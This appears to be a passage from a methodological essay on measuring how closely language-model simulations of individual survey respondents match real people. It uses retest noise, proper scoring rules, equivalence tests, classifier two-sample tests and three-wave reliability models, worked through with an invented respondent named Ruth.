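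The classic evidence on question order also comes from comparing groups. Schuman and Presser (1981), in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, describe a 1948 American experiment on whether the country should admit reporters from Communist countries. Just over a third of respondents agreed when this question came first, but nearly three quarters agreed when it followed a question about letting American reporters into Russia. With a difference that large, the order must have affected many people's answers, but the experiment cannot show which people were affected or whether they would be again.

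Mood seems to affect people's answers less than its reputation suggests. Schwarz and Clore (1983) telephoned different people on sunny and rainy days and found that those called on sunny days were more satisfied with their lives. Lucas and Lawless (2013) found no reliable effect of weather in answers from more than a million Americans. Eid and Diener (2004) followed the same students over three occasions, four weeks apart, and found that momentary influences on life satisfaction were small compared with the stable differences between people. Ahn and colleagues' finding that shifts in a person's overall level explained little of the noise also fits a small role for mood. Question wording and order seem more useful to tell a model about than mood.

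### The limit depends on what the model is told

Earlier, a person's deviation from the average answer had a stable part *s* and noise *e*. The noise now splits in two. Let *c* be the part that a predictor could work out from the circumstances, such as the person's mood or the wording of the question, and let *e* be whatever remains. If the three parts are uncorrelated,

variance of the answers = Var(*s*) + Var(*c*) + Var(*e*).

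A model with perfect information about the person but none about the circumstances can predict only *s*. Its highest possible correlation with the answers is √(Var(*s*) / total variance). If the model is also given the circumstances, it can predict *c* as well, and the limit becomes √((Var(*s*) + Var(*c*)) / total variance).

In Ahn and colleagues' data, the limit would rise from 0.78 to 0.86 if circumstances could explain a third of the noise. Explaining the shifts in people's overall level, which make up 1.3% of the variance, would raise it by less than 0.01, so any large gain would have to come from circumstances that affect answers to particular questions.

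Suppose a model is scored on exact agreement with Ruth's yes-or-no answers to whether her life is going well. She sleeps well on 60% of nights and says "yes" 90% of the time after those nights, but only 20% of the time after bad ones. Overall, she says "yes" 62% of the time, so a model without data on her sleep can match her at most 62% of the time. A model given that data predicts "yes" after good nights and "no" after bad ones, and is right 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 80% = 86% of the time. Her retest rate, the chance that she gives the same answer on two unrelated days, is only 53%.

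The gain disappears if sleep affects her less. If she still answers "yes" 60% of the time after a bad night, "yes" is the best guess every day, and the limit is 78% whether or not the model has data on her sleep. Information about circumstances raises exact agreement only when it changes the most likely answer.

In the framing experiment, a predictor without any information about the participants or which version they had read could do no better than guess the gamble every time, which would be right for 53% of them. A predictor given only the version each participant had read would be right for 75%. Information about the individuals could raise both figures.

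There is therefore no single limit on how closely a model can match Ruth. The limit depends on the person, the set of questions and what the model is told. Telling the model more can raise the limit but never lower it.

### Scoring a distribution instead of an answer

Exact agreement is a poor score for anyone who wants a simulation to vary as a person does, because it favours a model that always gives the person's most common answer. A developer who selects models by this score will end up with one that never varies. Ruth, for example, answers one question with "agree" 70% of the time, "neither" 25% and "disagree" 5%. If asked a hundred times, that model would say "agree" every time, while Ruth would give another answer about thirty times.

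The conflict goes away if the simulation supplies probabilities and researchers score those. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that Ruth gives answer *i*, and *q*ᵢ the probability that the model assigns to it. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, adds up the squared differences between the *q*'s and what happened, which counts as 1 for the answer she gave and 0 for all the others. Lower is better. If she gives answer *i*, the score is Σ*q*² − 2*q*ᵢ + 1, where Σ*q*² is the sum of all the squared *q*'s. Averaged over her answers, it comes to

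Σ(*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)² + 1 − Σ*p*ᵢ².

The first term is zero only when the model's probabilities equal Ruth's, so no other forecast can do as well on average. The rest does not depend on the model. Σ*p*ᵢ² is her retest rate, so the best attainable Brier score is the rate at which she fails to repeat herself. The retest rate understates the limit on exact agreement, but it gives the limit on the Brier score exactly.

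The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer. With the sign reversed it becomes a penalty, and its average is also lowest when the model's probabilities equal Ruth's. That lowest value is the entropy of her distribution, a measure of how unpredictable her answers are. The main practical difference from the Brier score is that the penalty is infinite when Ruth picks an answer to which the model gave no chance.

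The table compares four ways to simulate Ruth on this question. Where the simulation supplies probabilities, exact agreement uses the most likely answer.

| What the simulation supplies | Exact agreement | Brier score | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Agree", with certainty | 70% | 0.60 | infinite |
| One random draw from Ruth's distribution, treated as certain | 55.5% | 0.89 | infinite |
| Other people's frequencies (40% agree, 35% neither, 25% disagree) | 70% | 0.585 | 0.97 |
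| Ruth's own distribution | 70% | 0.445 | 0.75 |

Exact agreement does not distinguish three of the four rows. On the Brier score, Ruth's own distribution does much better than the rest, and the frequencies of strangers' answers do slightly better than the model that predicts her usual answer with certainty. The single random draw does worst, so a simulation that varies as she does must answer many times for its variation to be scored fairly.

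None of this requires a retest, because one answer from Ruth per question is enough to compute the scores. However, luck averages out only over many questions.

In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) scored models in this way against real individuals. For the human data, 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about work. The models were given eleven facts about each of 100 employees, such as age, position and sector. Fourteen of the models were decision models, a new kind that returns a probability for each point on the answer scale instead of text. The main measure was the ranked probability score, which is related to the Brier score but penalizes misplaced probability less when it lies close to the actual answer on the scale.

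Every decision model forecast the employees' answers worse than a forecast that gave everyone the answer frequencies of the other 163 people. The models did 6% to 55% worse, with a median of 20%, mostly because their average probabilities were off. Some also exaggerated the differences between respondents. The test could not have shown a close match to individuals, because even a regression on the same eleven facts, fitted to real people, improved on the frequencies by only 1.0%. The models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, but the test did not measure how well they could do with an interview or a long record of past answers.

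### How much models vary between runs

Ordinary language models return one answer at a time, so getting a distribution from them requires repeated runs. In data from the earlier *Plausible but Not Valid*, 31 models each answered 20 times on behalf of 30 of these employees. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that forecasts built from the repeated answers were 41% to 104% worse than forecasts based on the frequencies of other people's answers, with a median of 57%. Forecasts from a single answer were a median of 78% worse than that baseline. Treating every point on the scale as equally likely was 42% worse, measured across all hundred employees.

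They attribute most of the shortfall to distributions that are too narrow. The median entropy of the repeated answers was 0.32, about what a model would have if it gave one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. Other employees' answers had an entropy of 1.36. That comparison overstates the problem, because the second figure includes differences between people as well as each person's own variation.

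Retest rates allow a fairer comparison, because a distribution with retest rate *R* has an entropy of at least −ln *R*. Entropy is the average of −ln *p* over the person's answers, *R* is the average of *p*, and the average of −ln *p* is never smaller than −ln of the average of *p*. Park and colleagues' participants repeated 58% of their answers to personality items, so if those answers were independent draws, their average entropy was at least 0.54. The typical model, at 0.32, varies too little by comparison. On the General Social Survey, the retest rate was 79.5%, so the bound is only 0.23, and a model at 0.32 might vary as much as people do. Neither group answered the Lithuanian questionnaire, so the case that models vary too little is strong only if its five- and seven-point items have retest rates similar to those of personality items.

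Other studies find that most answers repeat. Six of the decision models returned the same probabilities when given the same 20 employees again, and the least consistent one repeated 89% of its rounded answers. In *Large Language Models as Simulative Agents for Neurodivergent Adult Psychometric Profiles* (2026), 77% to 87% of the simulated answers, reduced to two categories, were identical across two runs. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), however, reports limited self-consistency when models played security experts, and little similarity to the real experts.

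Developers can make a model vary more by raising its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words, but the model also has to vary on the same questions as the person. In the earlier survey, Ruth always gives the same answer to 59% of the questions and picks at random between two answers on the other 41%. A model that varied equally on every question, giving her usual answer 88.4% of the time, would repeat itself at her rate of 79.5%. But it would match her answers only 73% of the time, while a model with her actual distribution on each question would match them 79.5% of the time.

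There is some evidence that models vary in the wrong places. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes a study by Schröder and colleagues, who reworded moral scenarios slightly so that their meaning changed. People's ratings changed with the meaning, but the models rated both versions nearly the same. Tjuatja and colleagues, whom Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite, found that models also react to changes in wording that people do not react to. To reproduce a person's if-then pattern, a model has to react where the person reacts, and raising the temperature does not make it do so.

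Adding randomness can also hide what a model gets right about people. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė drew answers at random from the decision models' probabilities, the spread of answers to each question became much more realistic, but the correlations between questions resembled the human ones less for every model. For seven of the fourteen, the measure of resemblance fell by more than half. Each answer was drawn separately, and the random variation was larger than the differences the models had predicted between people. Human answers also contain a lot of independent noise, as Ahn and colleagues found, but the stable differences between people are large enough to remain visible despite it.

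### Variation that nobody wants copied

Some inconsistency is just carelessness. Suppose Ruth has a firm answer to every question on a five-point scale, but on a tenth of them she ticks a box at random without reading the question. She gives her firm answer 92% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time, so her retest rate is 84.8%. A little inattention can therefore look like ambivalence. It seems odd to call a simulation of Ruth unfaithful because it leaves out her inattention.

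Whether the lapses belong in the simulation depends on its purpose. A polling company forecasting the results of a real survey needs them, because the results will include lapses, but someone who wants to know what Ruth thinks about a proposal does not. If her rate of lapses is known, a researcher can remove them by subtracting 2 points from the probability of each answer and dividing by 0.9, which restores her firm answer to 100%.

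In practice nobody knows the rate of lapses, and answers alone may not reveal it. Repeating the questions under the same circumstances can identify reactions that recur, but it can't distinguish a lapse from an answer that reflects an even mix of considerations, since both look random from outside. Response times, attention checks and asking people how sure they are can help.

Jasberg and Sizov argue that recommender systems should use the scatter in a person's repeated ratings as information, instead of treating all such variation as a defect, as is usual. For example, a system might suggest a film that it would never have offered based on the person's average rating. They propose this as an idea for research and do not test whether it improves recommendations.

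Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets are a harder case, because people make those reversals while paying full attention. A simulation meant to predict Ruth should choose the safe bet and put a higher price on the long shot, as she does, but one that trades on her behalf should not. Another trader could charge it a little to exchange the safe bet for the long shot, then offer it a straight choice between the two. It would choose the safe bet and end up with the bet it started with and less money.

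## The view that a model can score within the noise and still differ systematically

A retest ratio doesn't measure the direction of a simulation's misses. Ruth's own misses largely cancel out over many answers, but a simulation's can all go the same way. Critics of the ratio think such a simulation differs from her in a way the score doesn't reflect.

### A persistent error inside the noise

In an invented example, Ruth's answers to each question scatter around her average for that question with a standard deviation of 1 point. Her simulation answers each question the same way every time, always 0.5 points below her average. Its mean squared error is 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, compared with 2 for her retest. The two errors would be equal only if the simulation's bias reached 1 point, the standard deviation of her own answers.

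A bias of that size is large compared with the differences between people. In the Twin-2K-500 answers that Ahn and colleagues analysed, the stable differences between people had a standard deviation only about 1.26 times that of the noise. A simulation could therefore miss each person's average answer by about 80% of the typical distance between one person and the group average, and still score as well as the retest. It would capture only 37% of the stable variance between people.

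When answers are noisier, a predictor can beat the retest without any information about the individual. The item-mean baseline has a mean squared error of Var(*s*) + Var(*e*), compared with 2 × Var(*e*) for the retest. The baseline is therefore better whenever the noise variance exceeds the stable variance, which is when reliability is below one half. In the economic games of Park and colleagues, people's choices in the same game correlated at only 0.44 between sessions. If the average and spread of the choices stayed the same, predicting the average choice for everyone would have produced a mean squared error about 11% lower than using the participants' own second choices.

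### Adding up the misses

Suppose Ruth answers 100 questions once each. A researcher subtracts her answer from the simulated one on every question and averages the differences, which gives a result close to −0.5. Her noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the standard error of this average is 1/√100 = 0.1, and the shift is five standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a shift that large less than one time in a million. Because the comparison is paired by question, differences between questions cancel out.

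Ruth's retest serves as a control. The average difference between her two sets of answers should be near zero, with a standard error of 0.14. If her second answers also average half a point lower than her first, she has probably changed, and the simulation may resemble her as she is now.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift *b* at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about (2.8 × σ/*b*)² answers, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If σ is 1 point, that is about 31 answers for a shift of 0.5 points and 784 for a shift of 0.1.

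The squared error is much worse at detecting the bias. On the same 100 answers it would be about 1.25, give or take 0.17. Even a researcher who knew the exact variance of Ruth's noise would see an excess of only 1.4 standard errors, because the score includes the square of the bias, which is tiny when the bias is small. Error scores are therefore poor at separating good predictors from slightly worse ones. When Jasberg and Sizov scored three artificial predictors on each round of their repeated trailer ratings, the predictors' ranking changed between rounds, and the best possible predictor did not always come first.

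Pooling works this well only if the noise on one question is unrelated to the noise on the others. If Ruth slept badly and marks everything a little low, asking more questions the same day will not average that out. In Ahn and colleagues' data, such shifts in a person's overall level made up about a thirtieth of the noise. Even that small share would raise the standard error over 100 questions from 0.10 to 0.21, leaving the simulation's bias only 2.4 standard errors from zero. Asking 25 questions on each of four days would raise that to 3.7.

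Researchers can also pool answers across people by asking a thousand participants one question each. This reveals a bias that the simulations share, but if the simulated answers are too high for half the people and too low for the other half, the average difference will be near zero. Detecting a bias in Ruth's own simulation requires many of her answers.

Errors can also cancel between questions. Suppose the simulation is half a point too low on 50 questions and half a point too high on the other 50. Its squared error is still 1.25, but the average difference is now about zero. A retest can reveal these errors. For each question, the researcher multiplies the simulation's error in the first session by its error in the second. If the errors come only from Ruth's noise, they have opposite signs half the time, and the products average zero. A persistent error *b* adds *b*² to the average, whether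 it is too high or too low. Here that is 0.25, with a standard error of 0.12 over 100 questions. That is only two standard errors above zero, compared with five for the constant shift, and reaching four takes 400 questions.

### Answers that match singly but not together

In a second invented example, Ruth answers two yes-or-no questions every day, one about whether her work is going well and one about whether she feels hopeful. She says "yes" to both on half the days and "no" to both on the other half. Her simulation picks each answer by a separate coin toss.

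Ruth and the simulation both say "yes" to each question half the time. The simulation matches her answer 50% of the time, which is also her retest rate, and no predictor could do better without information about the day. Any score calculated one question at a time will be the same for the simulation as for Ruth's own retest. But her two answers always agree on a given day, while the simulation's agree only half the time. Over ten days, the simulation's answers have a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing every day.

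Real links between answers are weaker, so detecting them takes more days of answers. If Ruth's answers agreed on 80% of days, a researcher with a 16-day record of unknown origin could attribute it to her whenever the answers agreed on at least 12 days. This rule would attribute to her 80% of her records and only 4% of the simulation's.

Wrong links between answers matter because people add answers up. Suppose Ruth takes a daily questionnaire with ten such questions, scored by the number of "yes" answers. If her answers all change together, she scores 10 on half of the days and 0 on the other half. Her simulation usually scores around 5 and scores 0 about once in three years. A clinic that calls patients who score 0 would call Ruth on half of the days, but it would almost never call her if it relied on the simulation's scores.

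Few studies question anyone on ten separate days. Questioning many people twice can partly make up for this, because researchers can check whether people whose answers to one question rose between sessions also gave higher answers to the other. This shows how the two answers are typically linked across people, but Ruth's may be linked differently.

### Kinds of systematic difference

The table lists six ways in which a simulation can differ from Ruth while its score stays close to her retest.

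| Difference | Invented example | Data that can expose it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | Half a point too low on everything | One answer to each of many questions | Average paired difference |
| Question-specific shift | Too low on politics, too high on family | Two answers to each of many questions | Average product of the two misses |
| Narrowed spread | Always "yes" where Ruth says "yes" 85% of the time | Repeated answers to the same questions | Comparison of variances or retest rates |
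| Wrong links between answers | Two answers agree half the time, but always for Ruth | Several answers on each of many days | Comparison of correlations, or of how often each combination occurs |
| Wrong reaction to changed circumstances | The same answer to two wordings where hers changes | Answers under each circumstance, in random order | Comparison of the size of the change |
| Missing rare answers | Never "no" where Ruth says "no" 1% of the time | Hundreds of answers | Count of the rare answer, or the log score |

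Asking the same question repeatedly quickly shows when a model's answers vary less than the person's. On the question Ruth answers "yes" to 85% of the time, she has only about a 4% chance of saying "yes" twenty times in a row, while the simulation that predicts her best would always do so.

To find out whether the simulation reacts wrongly to changed circumstances, researchers have to ask Ruth, as well as the simulation, both versions of a question.

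Rare answers need the most data to check, and they can be the ones that matter, as when Ruth is asked whether she has had chest pain. If she gives an answer 1% of the time, a simulation that never gives it matches her 99% of the time, while she matches herself on a retest only 98% of the time. It takes about 300 of her answers to have a 95% chance of seeing the rare one even once.

Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a model will pass the others. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* re-examines, among other experiments, one on a bias called proportion dominance, where the simulations' average effect had the wrong sign. Yet of all the experiments in that comparison, this was the one where the simulations best predicted which individuals would answer higher than others in the same condition, with a correlation of 0.26.

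### Showing that a difference is small

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. With only four of Ruth's answers, the average difference has a standard error of 0.5, so a bias of half a point would usually go unnoticed. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any difference is acceptably small. The researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they will accept, and the simulation passes only if the data rule out anything larger. In the usual version, called two one-sided tests, it passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

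Suppose another simulation of Ruth has an average difference of 0.1 points with a standard error of 0.1. The 90% interval runs from −0.06 to 0.26, so the simulation passes with a margin of 0.3 and fails with a margin of 0.2. Researchers who set the margin after seeing the interval can therefore choose the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, derives its margins from the data but uses them only to state which differences the data exclude. In one comparison of 33 cases, the estimated difference was 0.08 standard deviations, but the data could exclude only differences of about 0.43 or more. The paper counts such a result as inconclusive.

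Ruth's noise also limits how narrow the margin can be. With 100 answers, the interval extends 0.16 points on either side of the estimate, so even a perfect simulation cannot pass with a smaller margin, however many times it is run. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, call this limit the precision floor. They calculate that an experiment with two groups needs more than about 136 people per group for a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, and about 540 for a margin of 0.10. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives 0.05 as a typical margin for effects of this kind. By the same formula, that margin would require more than 2,160 people per group.

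A simulation can pass an equivalence test without having captured anything. Shao and colleagues looked at GPT-4's predictions for 156 expected effects from a collection of 70 survey experiments. With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, GPT-4 passed on 58 of them. A dummy that always predicted no effect passed on 72, including 42 of GPT-4's 58, because many of the human effects were close to zero. The other 16 are evidence that GPT-4 had predicted something, because a simulation that did not respond to the treatments would have passed where the dummy failed only 1.6 times on average.

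Shao and colleagues also simulated two experiments in which people learned how many others support action on climate change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed three of four equivalence tests on people's intentions, but the dummy would have passed all four. Beliefs about what other people think shifted by 0.351 standard deviations in the human participants and by 0.065 in the simulation. However, the researchers singled out this comparison after seeing the results.

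The item-mean baseline, which predicts the average answer to each item, is the counterpart of the dummy in Ruth's case. If her answers are on average within the margin of everyone else's, a simulation can pass a test of the average difference without using any information about her. Researchers should therefore run the same test on the baseline.

### The same problem in generic drugs

Drug regulators faced a similar problem when they had to decide whether a patient could safely switch from a brand-name drug to a generic copy. The amount of a drug that reaches a patient's blood varies from one dose to the next, even with the same product. The usual rule compares only averages. It requires the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' average levels in the blood to lie between 80% and 125%. *Individual bioequivalence revisited* (2001) explains that a further criterion was meant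 to ensure an individual patient could switch without any change in effect or safety.

That criterion, as set out in FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration, works much like a retest ratio. It compares the squared distance between the copy and the original with the squared distance between two doses of the original. For a sufficiently variable original, the formula is

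[(μ_T − μ_R)² + σ_D² + (σ_WT² − σ_WR²)] / σ_WR² ≤ θ.

Here μ_T and μ_R are the average levels for the copy and the original, on a logarithmic scale. σ_D² measures how much the difference between the products varies from patient to patient, σ_WT² and σ_WR² are the variances within one patient, and θ is the limit.

If Ruth is the original and her biased simulation is the copy, then in the first invented example the squared shift is 0.25, the shift is the same everywhere, and the variance is 0 for the simulation and 1 for Ruth. The formula gives 0.25 + 0 + (0 − 1) = −0.75, which is also the difference between the two squared errors, 1.25 and 2. A value of 0 would mean that the copy is as close to the original as the original is to itself. The simulation passes easily because its lack of variation lowers the value by 1, while its bias raises it by only 0.25.

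The guidance limits this trade by also requiring the estimated ratio of the averages to fall between 80% and 125%. A retest comparison for simulations similarly needs a limit on the average difference in addition to the overall score. There is still debate about how much a difference in variability should count against a difference in averages. *Trapezoid bioequivalence* (Soufsaf, Nekka and Li, 2022) proposes a criterion that lets regulators adjust the balance for each drug.

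### Training a classifier to find the difference

Researchers who do not know which kind of difference to look for can train a machine-learning model to find one. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the procedure. Researchers mix the person's answers with the simulated ones, label each by its source, and split the collection at random into two parts. They train a classifier on one part to predict the source, then count how often it is right on the other. If the person's answers and the simulated ones come from the same distribution, the classifier should be right about half the time. The standard error of this accuracy on *n* test cases is 1/(2√*n*), according to a formula in *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022). For 200 cases, that is 3.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 60% would be 2.8 standard errors above chance.

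The differences a classifier can detect depend on whether each case is a single answer or a group of answers. In the example with the two yes-or-no questions, a classifier given one answer at a time can do no better than 50%. If it is given both of a day's answers together, it can label every disagreeing pair as simulated and every agreeing pair as Ruth's. These labels are right for all of her days and half of the simulation's, or 75% overall.

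The type of classifier matters too. One that compares only average answers would stay at 50% in that example, because the averages are equal. Ramdas and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, proved that a test based on the accuracy of a simple linear classifier is nearly as powerful as the best possible test, but their proof covers only differences in averages. Another classifier might still detect a difference that the first one misses. The method also needs to reserve some data for testing, so it is a poor choice when Ruth has filled in only a few questionnaires.

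*Plausible but Not Valid* applied such a test to its survey of Lithuanian employees. It measured the probability that the classifier rates a random simulated respondent as more likely to be simulated than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance. The median across language models was 0.99 and the lowest was 0.97. The model with the highest overall similarity to the human data, on a score that combines answer frequencies, correlations and several other properties, scored 0.98 on this test. Two purely statistical generators scored 0.39 and 0.52, so the classifier could not pick out their answers, but they had the advantage of being fitted to the same employees' answers. The test compared groups of respondents, so it does not show how easily a classifier could tell one employee from that employee's own simulation.

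For one person, the test needs a control in which the same classifier tries to tell Ruth's earlier questionnaires from her later ones. She may have changed her mind or become used to the questions, and the classifier can detect either. If it tells her earlier questionnaires from her later ones 58% of the time, and her questionnaires from the simulation's 60% of the time, there is little evidence against the simulation. The control also reveals mistakes in the procedure, such as a date left in the file.

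### When no test could succeed

There is one case in which every test must fail. Let *C* stand for all the circumstances that could affect Ruth's answers, including the wording and order of the questions, her mood and what has happened to her. The simulation is statistically indistinguishable from her if, for every *C* and any number of answers,

P_simulation(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ | *C*) = P_Ruth(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ | *C*).

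The simulation is as likely as Ruth to produce any given combination of answers. A test turns those answers into a verdict, so any given verdict is also as likely for the simulation as for Ruth, and even the best classifier is right only half the time.

If the probabilities differ, the best classifier is right with probability ½ + *D*/2, where *D* is half the sum, over all possible records, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. On the two yes-or-no questions, Ruth's four possible pairs of answers have probabilities ½, ½, 0 and 0, while the simulation's are all ¼. *D* is therefore ½ and the best accuracy is 75%, as before. For a record of ten days, *D* is 1,023/1,024 and the best accuracy is 99.95%. If Ruth and the simulation each answer independently from day to day, a long enough record makes any fixed difference in their daily probabilities easy to detect.

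Nobody can confirm that a simulation meets this condition, because Ruth will never answer every possible question in every possible circumstance, and she cannot live the same day twice. A simulation that passes every test may still differ from her in untested circumstances, or by too little for the tests to detect.

### When a detectable difference is too small to matter

A simulation can be useful without matching a person exactly. With Ruth's noise at 1 point, about 3,100 answers are enough to reveal a shift of 0.05 points, but someone who wants to predict which film she will enjoy can ignore a shift that small. Deciding which shifts are small enough to ignore requires a margin, and the right margin depends on the use.

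Small systematic differences matter mainly because of averaging. A shift of 0.1 points is undetectable in a single answer with 1 point of noise. Averaging over 1,000 simulated people reduces the noise to about 0.03 points, but a shift they all share stays at 0.1 and becomes the larger error. Repetition has a similar effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* notes that its bounds do not rule out a slow build-up of small differences when models repeatedly process each other's output.

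The best way to justify a margin is to show that smaller differences would rarely change the decision at stake. Suppose a company launches products with an average rating above 3.5, and few of its products come within 0.3 points of that cutoff. A shift of less than 0.3 would seldom change a launch decision, so 0.3 is a defensible margin for this company. It would be too wide for a competitor whose products all rate between 3.4 and 3.6. The limits of 80% and 125% for generic drugs likewise rest on a clinical judgement about which products regulators should keep off the market. The type of difference also matters, because the company could estimate a constant shift from a sample of real answers and subtract it, but that would not fix wrong links between answers.

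Another option is to base the margin on how much people themselves vary, since nobody should object to a difference no larger than the one between Ruth on Monday and Ruth two weeks later. But unlike her own variation, a bias doesn't average out. The margin would also be widest for the most erratic people. If Ruth's noise doubled, the permitted bias would double too, even if her average opinions stayed the same. Regulators accept something like this for drugs whose levels in the blood vary a lot. FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), which replaced the 2001 guidance, covers limits scaled to the original drug's variability, both for those drugs and for drugs where small differences in dose can cause harm.

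*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that replaced one member of a group of human raters at a time with GPT-4o mini and measured how much the agreement within the group changed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The margin for passing came from the difference in agreement between two groups of people. For film ratings, agreement was 0.199 with and without the model, and the model passed with a margin of 0.025. For judgements of whether political statements were true, it failed with a margin of 0.034, although agreement was 0.098 without the model and 0.100 with it.

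The control replaced the human rater with random labels. This lowered agreement on the films by 0.035, which is outside the margin. On the political statements it lowered agreement by only 0.008, because the raters hardly agreed to begin with and each was just one of 43. Random labels failed the test there too, but the margin was four times as large as the drop they caused, so they would have passed with precise enough data.

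## Whether changed answers over time are chance or real change

Researchers who take any limit or margin from Ruth's retest assume that her answers changed by chance. She changed two of her ten answers in two weeks. If chance explains both changes, neither set of answers is more hers than the other, and no model could have predicted which one she would give. But she may have changed her mind. In that case, a simulation that still gives her Monday answers is using old information about her, and a fresh interview would correct it.

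Real change also distorts the comparison with her retest, because it lowers her retest rate but not the score of a simulation tested on answers from the day of the interview. The retest ratio then makes the simulation look more accurate than it is. If researchers use her later answers instead, the change lowers the simulation's score too, and may skew its errors in one direction. Someone testing for a systematic difference could then blame the model for errors that come from using an old interview. Real change also matters to people who want a simulation to vary as Ruth does, because a model that switched back and forth between her old and new opinions would not resemble her at either time.

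### Converse and Achen

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether changed answers reflect chance or real change. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse examined a panel of Americans who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed sides between interviews, yet answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. If opinions had been drifting, they would have drifted further in four years than in two. Converse concluded that many respondents had no real opinion on these questions and answered more or less at random. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the data fitted a model in which one group never changed their answers and everyone else answered at random.

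Christopher Achen reanalysed the panel in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), using a statistical model that separates opinions from measurement error. He found that opinions were very stable. The measurement error was not much smaller among people who knew and cared about politics, so he attributed it to vague questions rather than uninformed respondents.

Converse and Achen agree that most of the changes were noise. They disagree about whether people had real opinions behind their changing answers, which affects how closely a simulation could match them. Suppose a yes-or-no question splits the population evenly, and 80% of people repeat their answer when asked again. In a simple version of Converse's account, 60% of people have a firm opinion and always give it, while the other 40% answer at random. In a simple version of Achen's, everyone has a firm opinion, but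 the question is so vague that each person gives an answer that doesn't match their opinion 11.3% of the time. The best possible model would match 80% of answers in Converse's population and 88.7% in Achen's, so the limits differ despite the same retest rate, as they did in Ruth's two surveys.

It takes a fourth interview to help tell these two populations apart. A third doesn't help because three yes-or-no answers always contain either one matching pair or three. If, for each pair of interviews, 80% of people give the same answer both times, then exactly 70% must give the same answer all three times. With four interviews, 15% of people in Converse's population would say "yes" twice and "no" twice, compared with 6% in Achen's. Zaller and Feldman's account falls somewhere between the two, since in it people have real but mixed opinions and answer from whichever considerations come to mind.

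### What three interviews can separate

Three interviews can, however, separate noise from lasting change. The sociologist David Heise showed how in 1969, and Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, goes through the derivation. Treat each answer as the person's position at the time plus noise. Let ρ be the reliability of the answers, and let *s*₁₂ and *s*₂₃ be the correlations between people's positions at successive interviews, which measure stability. Noise weakens the correlation between any two interviews by the same factor ρ, however far apart they are, while change accumulates:

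*r*₁₂ = ρ × *s*₁₂

*r*₂₃ = ρ × *s*₂₃

*r*₁₃ = ρ × *s*₁₂ × *s*₂₃

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability:

ρ = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃.

Suppose answers correlate at 0.6 between the first and second interviews, 0.6 between the second and third, and 0.5 between the first and third. The reliability is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.72, and the stability is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 per step. If all the disagreement were noise, the correlation between the first and third interviews would also be 0.6. If it were all real change, that correlation would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

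With two interviews alone, the estimated share of variance due to noise would have been 40%, but the third lowers it to 28%. The third interview also allows an estimate of how much accuracy a simulation loses when its information is old. A model with perfect information about people's current positions could reach a correlation of √0.72, or 0.85, with their answers. If its information is one step old, the limit is 0.83 × 0.85 = 0.71, and if it is two steps old, 0.59. People's own earlier answers correlate less strongly with their current ones, at 0.60 after one step and 0.50 after two.

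Valera gives an example in which nearly all the change was real. In a Philippine training course on natural family planning, 74 adults took a knowledge test before the course, straight after it and six months later. Their scores on the first two tests correlated at only 0.59, which would normally make a test look unreliable, but Heise's formula gives a reliability of 0.98. People's rankings changed mainly because they learned different amounts.

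In *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey*, Hout and Hastings (2016) also used three interviews, though with different models, to estimate the reliability of 293 questions. Reliability was above 0.85 for 21% of the questions, between 0.70 and 0.85 for another 24%, and below 0.70 for more than half. Factual questions, especially about demography and religion, were generally more reliable than subjective ones.

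One of the three assumptions behind Heise's formula is that reliability is the same at every interview. Wiley and Wiley (1970) proposed an alternative that lets reliability vary but assumes the amount of noise stays constant. The two methods gave almost the same result in Valera's training data.

The formula also assumes that the noise at one interview is unrelated to the noise at another, which is false if people remember their earlier answers. If memory raised both of the shorter-gap correlations in the example from 0.60 to 0.65 but had worn off over the longer gap, the formula would give a reliability of 0.85 instead of 0.72.

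Finally, the formula assumes that a person's next position depends on the current one but not on earlier ones. Opinions that come and go break this assumption. In three interviews a year apart, for example, 60% of the variance might come from permanent opinions, 20% from sincere opinions that last a few weeks, and 20% from noise. All three correlations would then be 0.6, so the formula would give a reliability of 0.6 and a stability of 1. It would count the short-lived opinions as noise, although a model with recent information about the person might predict them.

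*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* reports that even minor violations of this last assumption can bias the reliability estimate considerably, and that the estimates vary widely from sample to sample when positions are not very stable. A small sample can also produce an impossible estimate. In Valera's other example, 30 students completed two attitude scales, and the stability of one scale came out above 1, the maximum for a correlation.

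### How often people change their minds for good

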